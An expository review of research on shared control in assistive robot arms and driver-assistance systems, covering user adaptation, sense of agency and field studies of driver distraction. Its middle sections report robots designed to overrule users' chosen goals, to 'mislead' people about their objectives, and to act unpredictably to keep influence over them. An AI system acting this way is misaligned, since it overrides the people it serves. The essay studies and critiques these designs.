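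But devices fail, and people may value a skill for its own sake. *Depending on Independence*, a first-person account of living with assistive technology, describes how a device for moving from wheelchair to bed gradually eroded a physical skill the author had worked hard to gain, though it also describes how early speech recognition software happened to retrain the author's handwriting.

Styler and colleagues found that many disabled users care a lot about doing things themselves. Ten people who used powered wheelchairs made popcorn with a robot arm, first with software that took over parts of the task when they asked and then by joystick alone. The task took about 940 seconds on average with the joystick and 328 with the software. The joystick was also more mentally demanding, but seven of the ten still preferred it. They spoke of independence and accomplishment, and one wanted a person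 to "teach it to me" rather than do it for them. Several liked the software as a backup for when they were ill or got stuck.

This was traded control, and participants might have welcomed blended assistance more. Styler and colleagues recruited at a sports event for veterans, where people may be unusually competitive, and the participants had better use of their arms than most people who own robot arms. Even so, the disability argument works best as a reason to let users decide how much unassisted skill matters to them, since it doesn't show that the skill is unimportant.

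### How much help people choose

If users understand assistance as a tool, they should be able to choose a sensible amount of it. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust a robot arm's assistance by asking for "more" or "less". An operator then changed the maximum α and how confident the software had to be before it assisted. Everyone settled on a setting for each of two tasks.

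In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people were slower with their chosen setting than with the maximum help they had already tried. In 14, they had to switch the joystick between directions of movement more often than with maximum help. They evidently wanted something besides speed and ease. When they readjusted the setting for the second task, the injured participants on average asked for more help and the uninjured participants for less, even though the uninjured group's performance got worse. Four injured people are too few to generalise from, but the difference is what one would expect if people weigh the effort of control against the value of having it.

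Part of that value may be the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects at assistance strengths from 0 to 1. They rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Their sense of agency fell as assistance increased, and it was higher when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (a correlation of 0.52). Wrong guesses can't explain the fall, because the software always knew the right object, and the arm moved only while the user was pushing the joystick.

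Collier and colleagues then gave the same people a dial for setting α themselves. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and exactly 0 in only 4.7%. So people seldom refused help altogether, but they usually didn't choose full assistance either. However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials participants didn't touch it after the task began. Many may have accepted the default because adjusting it was a distraction.

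One explanation for the loss of agency is the comparator model, in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the one they get. Collier and colleagues suggest that users expect the arm to follow their command exactly, whatever the value of α. If users learn how the assistance behaves, their expectations should change and some of the sense of agency should return. Aronson and Short's view implies such a recovery, but a single session is too short to test it. Collier and colleagues add that their results may not carry over to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. But they also cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries ended up more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy, even though autonomy took much less effort.

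People don't perform best when they set the strength of the assistance themselves. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, 12 people steering a cursor succeeded in 72.1% of trials without help, 86.8% when they set the strength and 98.3% when the software set it. A designer who cares only about success would therefore let the software set it.

Not everyone wants to keep control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, had 30 healthy adults direct simulated kitchen robots with their eye movements and brain signals. Most preferred full automation, which they found easier to use and less work. Their sense of agency tended to be higher with shared autonomy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Brain signals are a noisy and tiring way to give commands, and people may care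 less about control when it takes so much effort.

### When adapting means giving up control

The results hardest to reconcile with the view that users adapt intelligently come from Aronson and Short's own bubble game. At full assistance, 10 of the 24 players said they pressed keys at random, and 8 said they gave hardly any input. One tried to aim as before but "devolved to mashing the arrow keys".

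Pressing keys at random may still have been a good strategy. All the bubbles were worth the same, so players had no reason to prefer one, and pressing any key made some bubbles look like more likely targets than others, which helped the machine choose. Scores were highest at this setting. But many players seem to have started pressing keys at random without understanding why it worked. Some thought the system ignored them entirely. At least one player found a more deliberate method, letting the machine play until the ball was too far from any bubble and then sending it in the right direction.

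Random input would be a bad habit with the two bottles, where the user wants a particular one. The game can't show whether its players would have taken back control if the choice had mattered. A version in which some bubbles deducted points would be a better test, because only players who had adapted intelligently, rather than given up, would start steering again.

Users learn whatever behavior the designers set the assistance up to reward, so even clever adaptation can leave them worse off. Stroke patients who push just hard enough to trigger a robot have learned how it works, as have drivers who learn the timing of their car's attention reminders and look back at the road just before the next one. Both groups have become better at using the machine but may be losing something it was supposed to protect.

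## The case for machines that steer how users adapt

Drivers who learn the timing of an attention reminder are adapting to a rule that their car's designers chose. The third view is that designers should choose such rules with the user's adaptation in mind. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) argue that robots increasingly have information their users lack, and that a robot wastes this information if it always follows its user. They prefer a robot that acts as an equal partner and guides people towards better ways of doing a task.

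In the two-bottle example, a standard system would help the user reach the left bottle, although the right one is the better choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues designed a system for this situation that assumes the user's goal may change and plans the arm's movements partly to influence that goal.

### Estimating how readily a user adapts

The system infers the user's goal from the joystick in the usual way, but also assumes that the user is watching the arm and may decide to go along with the arm's movements.

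How likely this is depends on the user's adaptability, a. When the robot is clearly heading for the other bottle, the user switches to that bottle with probability a at each step and otherwise sticks to the original goal. A user with a = 0 never switches, and one with a = 1 switches at once. But users can't see the robot's goal directly and have to work it out from the arm's movements, so the chance of a switch is:

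P(switch) = a × P(user thinks the robot is heading for the other bottle)

An arm moving straight ahead could be heading for either bottle, which halves the chance.

The model assumes that users remember only the last few steps when they judge the robot's goal, rather than everything the arm has done so far. This follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people rarely have the time or mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that a memory of one step was enough, because most people who changed their minds did so in response to the arm's latest movement.

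The system's objective must also take the user's wishes into account. When two partners carrying a table pull in opposite directions, the table stays where it is, so disagreement itself prevents progress. The robot arm can move despite disagreement because the joystick does not control it directly, and software designed only to reach the better bottle would ignore the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for every step on which the robot seems to the user to be pursuing a different goal. The penalty represents the trust that a robot loses by overruling people.

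Finally, the system has to plan when it can observe the arm's position but not the user's goal or adaptability. Nikolaidis and colleagues use a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is visible and part is hidden. The software keeps a probability for every combination of the two goals and five values of adaptability, a, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It then chooses the movement with the highest expected total reward, including the value of the information that the user's reaction would provide. In the example that Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues describe, the arm first moves straight ahead, which brings it closer to both bottles while the software detects whether the user keeps pushing left.

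If the five values of a are equally likely at first, their average is 0.5. The arm then moves clearly to the right. If the user follows, Bayes' rule raises the average to 0.75. If the user keeps pushing left, the average falls to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. One or two disagreements are therefore enough to tell many users apart.

### When it pays to persist

Nikolaidis and colleagues set the reward at 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the user's bottle, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement. A user who switches with probability a per step takes 1/a steps on average to switch. If the robot persists with the better bottle, it therefore loses about 0.32/a in penalties and gains 1 in reward, so persisting is worthwhile only if a is greater than about 0.32.

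This approximation assumes that the disagreement can last as long as the user keeps resisting. In fact it ends when the arm reaches a bottle, and the system then receives its reward of 11 whether or not the user has agreed. The last column below shows the difference this makes if the arm needs five steps.

| Adaptability (a) | Average steps until the user switches | Cost of disagreement | Net gain, no time limit | Net gain, five steps |
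|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.28 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0 | never switches | unlimited | unlimited loss | −0.60 |

With only three steps to go, the penalty can't exceed 0.96, so the arm would do better to carry on even against a user who will never agree. Something like this happened in Nikolaidis and colleagues' simulations, where completely stubborn users sometimes began by pushing straight ahead. By the time the software had detected their stubbornness, the arm was so close to its preferred bottle that it went there anyway.

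The approximation leaves out other things too. The real system isn't given *a* in advance, and it can persist for a step or two and then give up, so a first attempt carries a smaller penalty than the table indicates. Ambiguous movements also carry a smaller penalty than clear ones. If the user thinks each bottle is equally likely to be the target, the penalty for a step straight ahead is 0.16 instead of 0.32, though the step is also less likely to change the user's mind.

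### The experiment with three robots

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the system on 51 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles from a table. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle they wanted to clear first. The experimenters then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal. One group worked with a robot that always went to its preferred bottle, another with a robot that followed the user, and a third with the mutually adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times.

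Nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot had switched to the robot's goal by the last trial. Twelve did so in at least one trial, compared with 2 of the 17 whose robot followed them. Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. The robot's behaviour evidently caused most of the change.

Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, and ratings of how well the person and the robot had worked together averaged 3.91. Both were significantly higher than for the robot that never followed its user. Neither differed significantly from the ratings of the robot that did, though a difference of half a point could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention no warning for the group whose robot never followed them, but describe telling the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow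 their inputs. Some of the first group's distrust may therefore have come from surprise at the robot's behavior.

### Why influence fades

Three trials are too few to show whether such influence lasts. The model also assumes that *a* stays the same throughout the task, but people who have watched a robot many times may start to respond to it differently.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied this over dozens of encounters. They call a robot's behaviour influential if it leads a person to act differently and earns the robot a higher expected reward than the behaviour it started with. Under this definition, the person doesn't have to benefit, and the influence may or may not be manipulation.

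Their main evidence comes from simulated traffic in which a person drove one car and software drove another, so the two did not share control. They also had opposing goals, since drivers scored points for getting ahead and the software earned reward for slowing them down. The software treated each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other makes the best reply. For example, it might merge in front of a driver because the driver's best reply would be to brake.

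Ten people drove in a simulator, and 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass. Each person met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The simulator drivers first practised alone until they reached expert scores, so that later gains would not simply reflect better driving. By the last encounter, the online participants were passing the car significantly more often than at first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The simulator drivers also got significantly further along the road. Sagheb and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but their test statistics imply an average change of about 1.1 standard deviations, ranging from roughly 0.8 on the highway to 1.8 at the roundabout. These changes are large, but they come from only ten people.

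The car's influence faded because people learned what it would do. Sagheb and colleagues observed that online participants came to ignore its moves, while those in the simulator anticipated and avoided them. Suppose, for example, that a driver gains 1 point by passing, gains nothing by yielding, and loses 10 points in a collision. Passing is then the better choice if the driver thinks there is less than a 1 in 11 chance that the car will hold its course. A new driver may put the chance at one half and yield. But a driver who has edged forward several times and seen the car give way will soon put it below 1 in 11, and the car's manoeuvre will no longer make that driver yield.

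Like Aronson and Short's players and passers-by, the drivers learned how the machine worked. An assistive arm may influence its users for longer, because they benefit from following a good suggestion, whereas these drivers lost points by yielding.

### Planning for users who keep changing

To keep its influence, a robot needs a model of how people's responses change. The model that Sagheb and colleagues propose has two hidden parts. One, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the set of rules by which the person changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges". Each step works as follows:

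- the person's action depends on the situation and on z
- the next z depends on the situation, both parties' actions, the current z and φ
- the next φ depends on the situation, both parties' actions and the current φ

A driver who slows down after a merge has changed z, while one who has seen many merges and now speeds up to block them has changed φ. Earlier methods either left φ out or kept it fixed. In the bottle experiment, for instance, the user's goal corresponds to z and their adaptability belongs to φ, and Nikolaidis and colleagues kept adaptability constant.

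The robot can't observe z or φ, so Sagheb and colleagues use the same kind of planning as Nikolaidis and colleagues, but over a longer period. A manoeuvre that works now scores lower if it teaches the driver to resist later. The full calculation soon becomes too large to solve, so designers have to simplify it.

Sagheb and colleagues tried a simplified version on a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone flew across their path, 25 times with each of two control programs. The standard program always made the drone back away when the person came within a set distance. The new program rewarded movements that kept the person unsure of the drone's priorities. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. With the new program, the drone spent significantly less time backing away, by about 0.7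 standard deviations according to the published test statistic. That test treated crossings as independent, although they came from only 11 people, so it overstates how certain the result is. The standard drone's influence also appeared to fade, but the difference between its first and last eight crossings wasn't statistically significant.

The second study used something closer to the full calculation. Twenty people each met three kinds of autonomous car, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the standard Stackelberg method, another added random noise to it, and the third planned for changes in the driver. All three slowed drivers down at first, but only the third kept doing so. The type of car had a reliable but modest effect on drivers' progress. Over all the encounters, it accounted for about 14% of the variation on the highway and 4% at the intersection,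 as calculated from the published statistics.

The noisy car was less predictable than the standard one but still lost its influence. Small random movements don't make a driver doubt that the car will eventually give way. In the calculation above, a car that held its course one time in five would keep the driver's estimate of that chance at 20%, well above the 9% below which passing becomes worthwhile. Participants in the study found the third car harder to predict than the other two.

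In an earlier paper from the same project, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) describe this method openly. They observe that designers usually want robots to reveal their intentions, and propose that robots may instead "mislead" people about their objectives. Another approach is deterrence. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with a virtual self-driving car and found that punishing drivers for bullying the car discouraged them from doing it.

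Unpredictability also lowers people's trust and comfort. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove alongside three versions of a merging car, 20 times each. One was predictable and accommodating, one was deliberately unpredictable, and one switched between the two. The switching car became unpredictable when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. Median comfort was 5, 4 and 2, respectively. Drivers increasingly took advantage of the predictable car, while the switching car limited this behavior about as well as the unpredictable one did.

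Mun and colleagues also tested whether a car could keep its influence by being assertive but predictable. It couldn't in simulation, where drivers got just as far as they did with the accommodating car. But Mun and colleagues had programmed the simulated drivers to turn aggressive once they were sure what the car would do, so the result largely follows from that assumption.

Varying an assistive arm's behaviour to preserve its influence would be a poor way to steer the user, because it would make the arm harder to use. The people who learned to hold Aronson and Short's arm steady above a cup could do so only because it responded consistently.

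### Influence that doesn't have to last

A robot has less need to keep influencing a user who has learned something true from it. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) aim for this kind of learning in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*. They assume that people act on an internal model of the robot and the task, and that this model may be wrong. For example, someone new to a robot arm may not expect it to lag behind their commands. Each movement the person sees changes their model, and the robot can affect what they learn because it contributes to the movement.

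Tian and colleagues recorded people learning to control an unfamiliar robot and trained a neural network to predict how a person's internal model changes after each step, without assuming that people learn by Bayes' rule or any other known method. Because they couldn't observe internal models directly, they trained the network to find the sequence of changes that best explained the recorded commands, assuming that people mostly do what seems best to them at the time. The robot then used the trained network to plan its actions. When the aim was teaching, its reward fell with the remaining error in the person's internal model and with the size of its own interventions, which favored teaching quickly and then stopping.

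Tian and colleagues tested this by having ten people guide a robot arm around a diamond-shaped path with hand gestures. The software made the arm drift in one direction, and participants had to learn to compensate. They learned on their own in one condition, and in the other the robot blended its commands with theirs at α = 0.5 and at first exaggerated the drift to make it easier to notice. Participants' own commands were significantly closer to ideal with the robot's help, but they didn't feel that they had performed better or understood the robot better. Each attempt lasted only about a minute, and the researchers measured the commands while the teaching program was running, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted.

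A robot might even teach by failing. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a table-clearing task in which people don't know at first that the robot can't locate one of the bins and may push that bin while reaching for a bottle. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues explain that a robot planning with their model of human adaptation may fail on purpose so that its partner learns what it can't do.

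Tian and colleagues also simulated users whose goals could change. In one case, a user wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. An assistant that accounted for learning pushed hard towards that tray early and could then help less. An assistant that assumed a fixed goal pushed too weakly to change the user's mind, and after repeated disagreement it carried out the user's commands.

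### Who knows the better goal?

All these assistants depend on the robot having the right goal. Tian and colleagues say of their simulations, "we assume that the robot knows best". Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed the same about the two bottles, but they defined the "better" bottle as whichever one the participant hadn't chosen. The 9 people who ended up with it gained nothing by changing, so the experiment shows that a robot can steer people without showing that it will steer them to a better choice.

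If the robot is wrong, the most adaptable users lose the most, because they are the ones who follow it. The earlier calculation can include this risk. Suppose the robot is right with probability q, and that moving the user to its bottle gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The expected gain is then 2q − 1, and persisting pays only if:

q > 0.5 + 0.16/a

The robot would need to be right at least 82% of the time with a user who switches half the time, and 66% of the time even with a user who switches at once. A system that treats its own goal as certain omits this condition and will persist too often.

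How serious the objection is depends on whether the robot is correcting the user's means or changing the user's aim. In the tray example, the user wants to put the object away and the robot has detected which tray has room. The robot is correcting the means, and a sensor reading can show whether it is right. Tian and colleagues note that this user's underlying aim could be described as constant, with only the subgoal changing. If a robot steered its user from tea to coffee, no sensor reading could show whether it was right.

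Nikolaidis and colleagues reply that their robot gives way to users who insist. If a user keeps pushing left, the software lowers its estimate of a, and the arm soon goes to the left bottle. This safeguard sets their robot apart from one that always goes its own way, but it protects only people able and willing to insist. Someone who tires quickly or finds the joystick hard to hold may stop pushing, and the software would count that as adapting, even though the person still wants the left bottle. Even insisting can come too late, as it did for the simulated users who ended up at the wrong bottle despite never agreeing.

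A robot could instead give its reasons and let the user decide. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested something close to this with 151 people online, who had to work with a robot to get a table through a door. The robot's preferred way of turning the table gave its sensors a view of the exit. When the robot communicated only through its movements, 60% of people adopted its way. When it could also give an instruction, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did, and trust stayed about the same. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, which was not significantly more than with movements alone. Several people didn't believe it. Dropping the words "I think" in a follow-up made no significant difference, and one participant commented that "the robot was wrong,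 which made me not trust it".

People were thus more willing to follow an instruction than to accept that the robot knew better. But the robot never told them its actual reason, which was that it couldn't see the door from the other side. With that information, people could have judged for themselves whether to follow the instruction.

If a robot reliably gives way when users insist, users will learn over many uses to insist, so this safeguard also makes it harder for the robot to keep its influence. This may be acceptable for an assistive arm, since users get the bottle they want and the robot goes back to ordinary assistance. Sagheb and colleagues' methods could restore the robot's influence, but by making users less sure that insisting will work, they would weaken the protection that Nikolaidis and colleagues rely on.

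## Whether drivers pay less attention the longer they use assistance

Most of the robot-arm experiments lasted less than an hour, but researchers have filmed drivers for weeks at a time in ordinary traffic, so driving provides the best field evidence of how assistance changes habits. People who hold the first two views disagree about this evidence, because the same recordings can show drivers both getting better at using a car's systems and doing less of the driving.

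Road-safety researchers were studying such changes long before cars could steer themselves. In 1990, the OECD defined behavioural adaptation as behaviour that follows a change to roads or vehicles and was "not intended by the initiators of the change". *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of ships that sailed faster once they had radar, which offset some of the added safety. Drivers in a simulator also went faster with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car when the traffic ahead is slower.

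Researchers have several explanations for why drivers might pay less attention the longer they use assistance. One is that people accept a certain level of risk, so they drive less carefully in a safer car. Another is that people keep the difficulty of a task roughly constant, so a driver with less to do may speed up or pick up a phone, even if the car is no safer.

People may also react badly with new assistance simply because they don't yet know what it can't do. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), drivers who lack this knowledge should improve with experience, whereas behavioural adaptation should persist or get worse. Improvement would fit the view that users adapt intelligently, and persistent or worsening reactions would fit the erosion view.

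### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had previously used partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and requires drivers to keep watching the road. Tesla's version, Autopilot, also required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

Autopilot checked whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel with a sensor that measured turning force. If it detected too little force, the car's screen silently flashed a blue light and showed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver usually had up to 15 seconds to respond before the car sounded tones. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and switched Autopilot off for the rest of the trip, a penalty known as a lockout.

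Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent, and escalated reminders became 64% less frequent. Mueller and colleagues also examined what drivers did from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

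The drivers had learned how the system worked. Multiplying the figures in the table gives rough rates for the reminders. Reminders that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, perhaps because drivers had discovered how much force the sensor needed. Reminders that began while the driver had no hand on the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. Drivers also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

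The total time drivers spent with a reminder active hardly changed. Mueller and colleagues' estimates of the frequency and length of reminders imply about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. Drivers' lapses had become shorter but more frequent. That may be safer, since the risk of a crash grows the longer a driver looks away. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research organisation that funded the analysis, points out in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

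It is not so clear whether drivers watched the road less. Around first-stage reminders, glances away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the screen fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road can have changed very little. New owners may look at the screen a lot because they are still learning what it shows.

The sensor couldn't tell where drivers were looking, and Autopilot did not use the car's driver-facing camera to monitor attention at the time. A driver could satisfy the system by nudging the wheel while reading a phone, and 126 times drivers nudged it with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand. The sensor also missed many hands that were on the wheel, since drivers were already touching it in about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that such a system can train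 people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

Designers can therefore shape drivers' habits, as the third view holds, but they may change only the behaviour they measure. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, which suggests that the penalty worked, but 12 of the 16 lockouts came from one driver, so the decline mostly shows how that person changed.

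The study has other limits besides its small sample. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all 14 were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues examined only the periods around reminders, so their results don't show how attentive the drivers were during the rest of a trip. They also made no comparison with unassisted driving, which leaves open whether the same people would have picked up their phones anyway.

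### Three groups of Volvo drivers

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues compared assisted with unassisted driving. They lent Volvo S90 saloons to 29 people for four weeks each. Drivers could use adaptive cruise control alone, use Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring, or drive without either. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into those who drove before both updates (group A), between them (group B) and after both (group C).

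The table shows the share of time on motorway-type roads that the drivers spent using phones or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. Each cell gives the share for the first two weeks, then for the last two.

| Group | No assistance | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 9.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% |
| B (10 people) | 12.8% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 16.3% | 7.4% → 24.7% |
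| C (9 people) | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.7% → 17.9% | 31.8% → 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Both groups started out less distracted with it than without it, so part of the increase may be because they were unusually cautious at first. Group C was distracted nearly a third of the time from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers relax only once they trust the system, while others adapt almost immediately.

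These percentages are based on very different amounts of driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes. A quarter of group B's time is only nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming, so a few meals could account for the figure. The increase in group B was statistically significant, while group A's narrowly missed significance. Group C's figures are more dependable because they come from almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist use over the month, but they show a high level of distraction without an increase.

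Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and probably did so more often on easy stretches of road, where people are more willing to eat or use a phone even without assistance. Overall, they used assistance somewhat less in the second half of the trial. If the people who distrusted Pilot Assist stopped using it, the remaining users would look more distracted on average even if no individual driver had become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues think such dropouts probably exaggerated the change they had found in an earlier analysis.

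Group C differed from the others in several ways besides its software. The researchers had recruited its members for how much they drove on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the assistance, whereas the earlier training had stressed its limits. Reagan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the earlier analysis, which covered ten Volvo drivers and ten drivers of Range Rover Evoques that had only adaptive cruise control. IIHS later found errors in its coding of the Volvo videos. It recoded them and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks. According to the corrected figures, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17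 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

These ten Volvo drivers are also group A in *Rinse and repeat*, so the two analyses are not independent evidence. Hands-off driving increased by a large multiple but remained uncommon. In the 2024 analysis, group A drove with both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, while group B almost never did so.

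### Assistance that leaves the driver steering

Adaptive cruise control on its own did not always reduce attention. Group A was less distracted with it than without it throughout the trial. Group B's odds of being distracted were about twice as high with it as without it in the second half, and group C's were slightly higher with it in the first half but not in the second. In the withdrawn Range Rover results, drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when they used cruise control, and increasingly so over time.

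Cruise control might do less harm than lane centring partly because the driver still has to steer. The Federal Highway Administration's study supports this. Forty-eight people each made four drives in a simulator over about two weeks. A quarter had no assistance, and the others had advanced cruise control, lane keeping or both. The lane keeping only vibrated the seat near the edge of the lane and steered the car back if it crossed the line, so everyone had to steer for most of the drive.

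On the first drive, all four groups looked through the windscreen for about the same share of the time. By the third, people with cruise control were looking at the road more than people without it, who spent more time looking inside the car. The researchers think that drivers who trusted the system to control their speed no longer had to check their speed themselves. This behavioural adaptation increased attention to the road.

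The study also tested emergencies by having a deer run or a barrel roll into the driver's path on the first and last drives. Experience with assistance did not significantly change how often people crashed, but the test was not sensitive enough to rule out an effect. More than 80% of drivers hit the obstacle, so it was nearly as hard to avoid for attentive drivers as for inattentive ones. People with lane keeping alone were less likely to brake than the other groups on both drives, for reasons that are unclear. Drivers also have less opportunity to eat or answer messages during a laboratory drive of about half an hour than during a month of commuting.

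The opposite change can occur on real roads. A study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tested drivers before and after they had used partial automation for six to eight weeks. Attention to driving fell significantly on the simpler road, and the researchers suggest that drivers may at first pay more attention with partial automation than without it. This fits the cautious start in groups A and B. The drop on the simpler road also suggests the type of road matters, since easy roads leave drivers with the most spare attention.

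Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 people in Australia about driver assistance and identified four themes: declining driving skills, a changed sense of risk, less mental and physical involvement in driving, and adaptation to the car's warnings. They found that over-reliance was common. Interviews can reveal changes that cameras miss, such as a shift in a driver's sense of risk, but they can't show how large the changes are. Drivers may also misjudge whether their own skills have declined.

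The field studies provide good evidence that many drivers do other things while partial automation is on. The evidence that this becomes more common over weeks is weaker, because it comes mainly from small groups, some of whom barely used the system. The group that used Pilot Assist most was distracted from the beginning.

### Whether sharing control protects attention

Abbink argues that drivers stop paying attention because designers make the driver and the car take turns being in control, when the two should share it. In his debate with de Winter and Petermeijer, he defends haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel. The driver can feel what the car is about to do and correct it without switching the assistance off. Because drivers never stop steering, Abbink expects them to stay alert, keep their skills and notice when the system reaches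 its limits.

He cites a simulator experiment in which the car's sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation ran off the road.

De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that shared control has its own kind of behavioural adaptation. In another simulator study, people drove 7% faster on average with shared steering (113.3 km/h) than without it (105.7 km/h). A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a crash would involve about 15% more energy. The researchers prevented the increase in speed by weakening the steering help above a certain speed. This is an example of the third view, since it removes the benefit of a habit that the designers don't want.

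De Winter also argues that people make mistakes even when they are involved. He uses an experiment in which drivers had to avoid a pedestrian while automation steered either correctly or into oncoming traffic. He calculates that if the automation is right in 99% of emergencies, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions when it steers alone, 55 when it shares control using strong forces, and 228 when it uses weak ones. He adds that automation alone would still do better than shared control if it were right only 75% of the time. For that to be true of strong shared control, drivers must have crashed in at least 86% of the cases in which the automation steered the wrong way. So they were holding the wheel but could seldom overrule the automation, much like the users in the bottle example at a high α.

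This calculation is about emergencies, in which the machine takes full control for a second or two, too briefly for a driver to develop bad habits. Abbink accepts automatic emergency braking for a similar reason, because nobody drives at an obstacle expecting the car to brake. His argument is about the long periods between emergencies. In the concluding part of the debate, Petermeijer finds it plausible that shared control keeps drivers engaged but says there is little evidence for it. He writes that a driver might be "physically engaged (hands-on) but mentally distracted (mind-off)". He proposes trading control on simple roads, where the car can give plenty of warning, and sharing it on more complex ones, where the car may need correcting at any moment.

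The Volvo trial offers some evidence, because de Winter counts Pilot Assist as haptic shared control. Group B kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time and still became more distracted, as Petermeijer feared, but it used the system too little for this to be more than weak evidence. Group C's software had been changed to let drivers steer more before lane centring switched off, and its drivers also got more insistent reminders. In the last two weeks, that group's spells of hands-off driving lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 11.1 in group A, though the reminders alone may explain the difference. Group C was still distracted for a third of the time with Pilot Assist.

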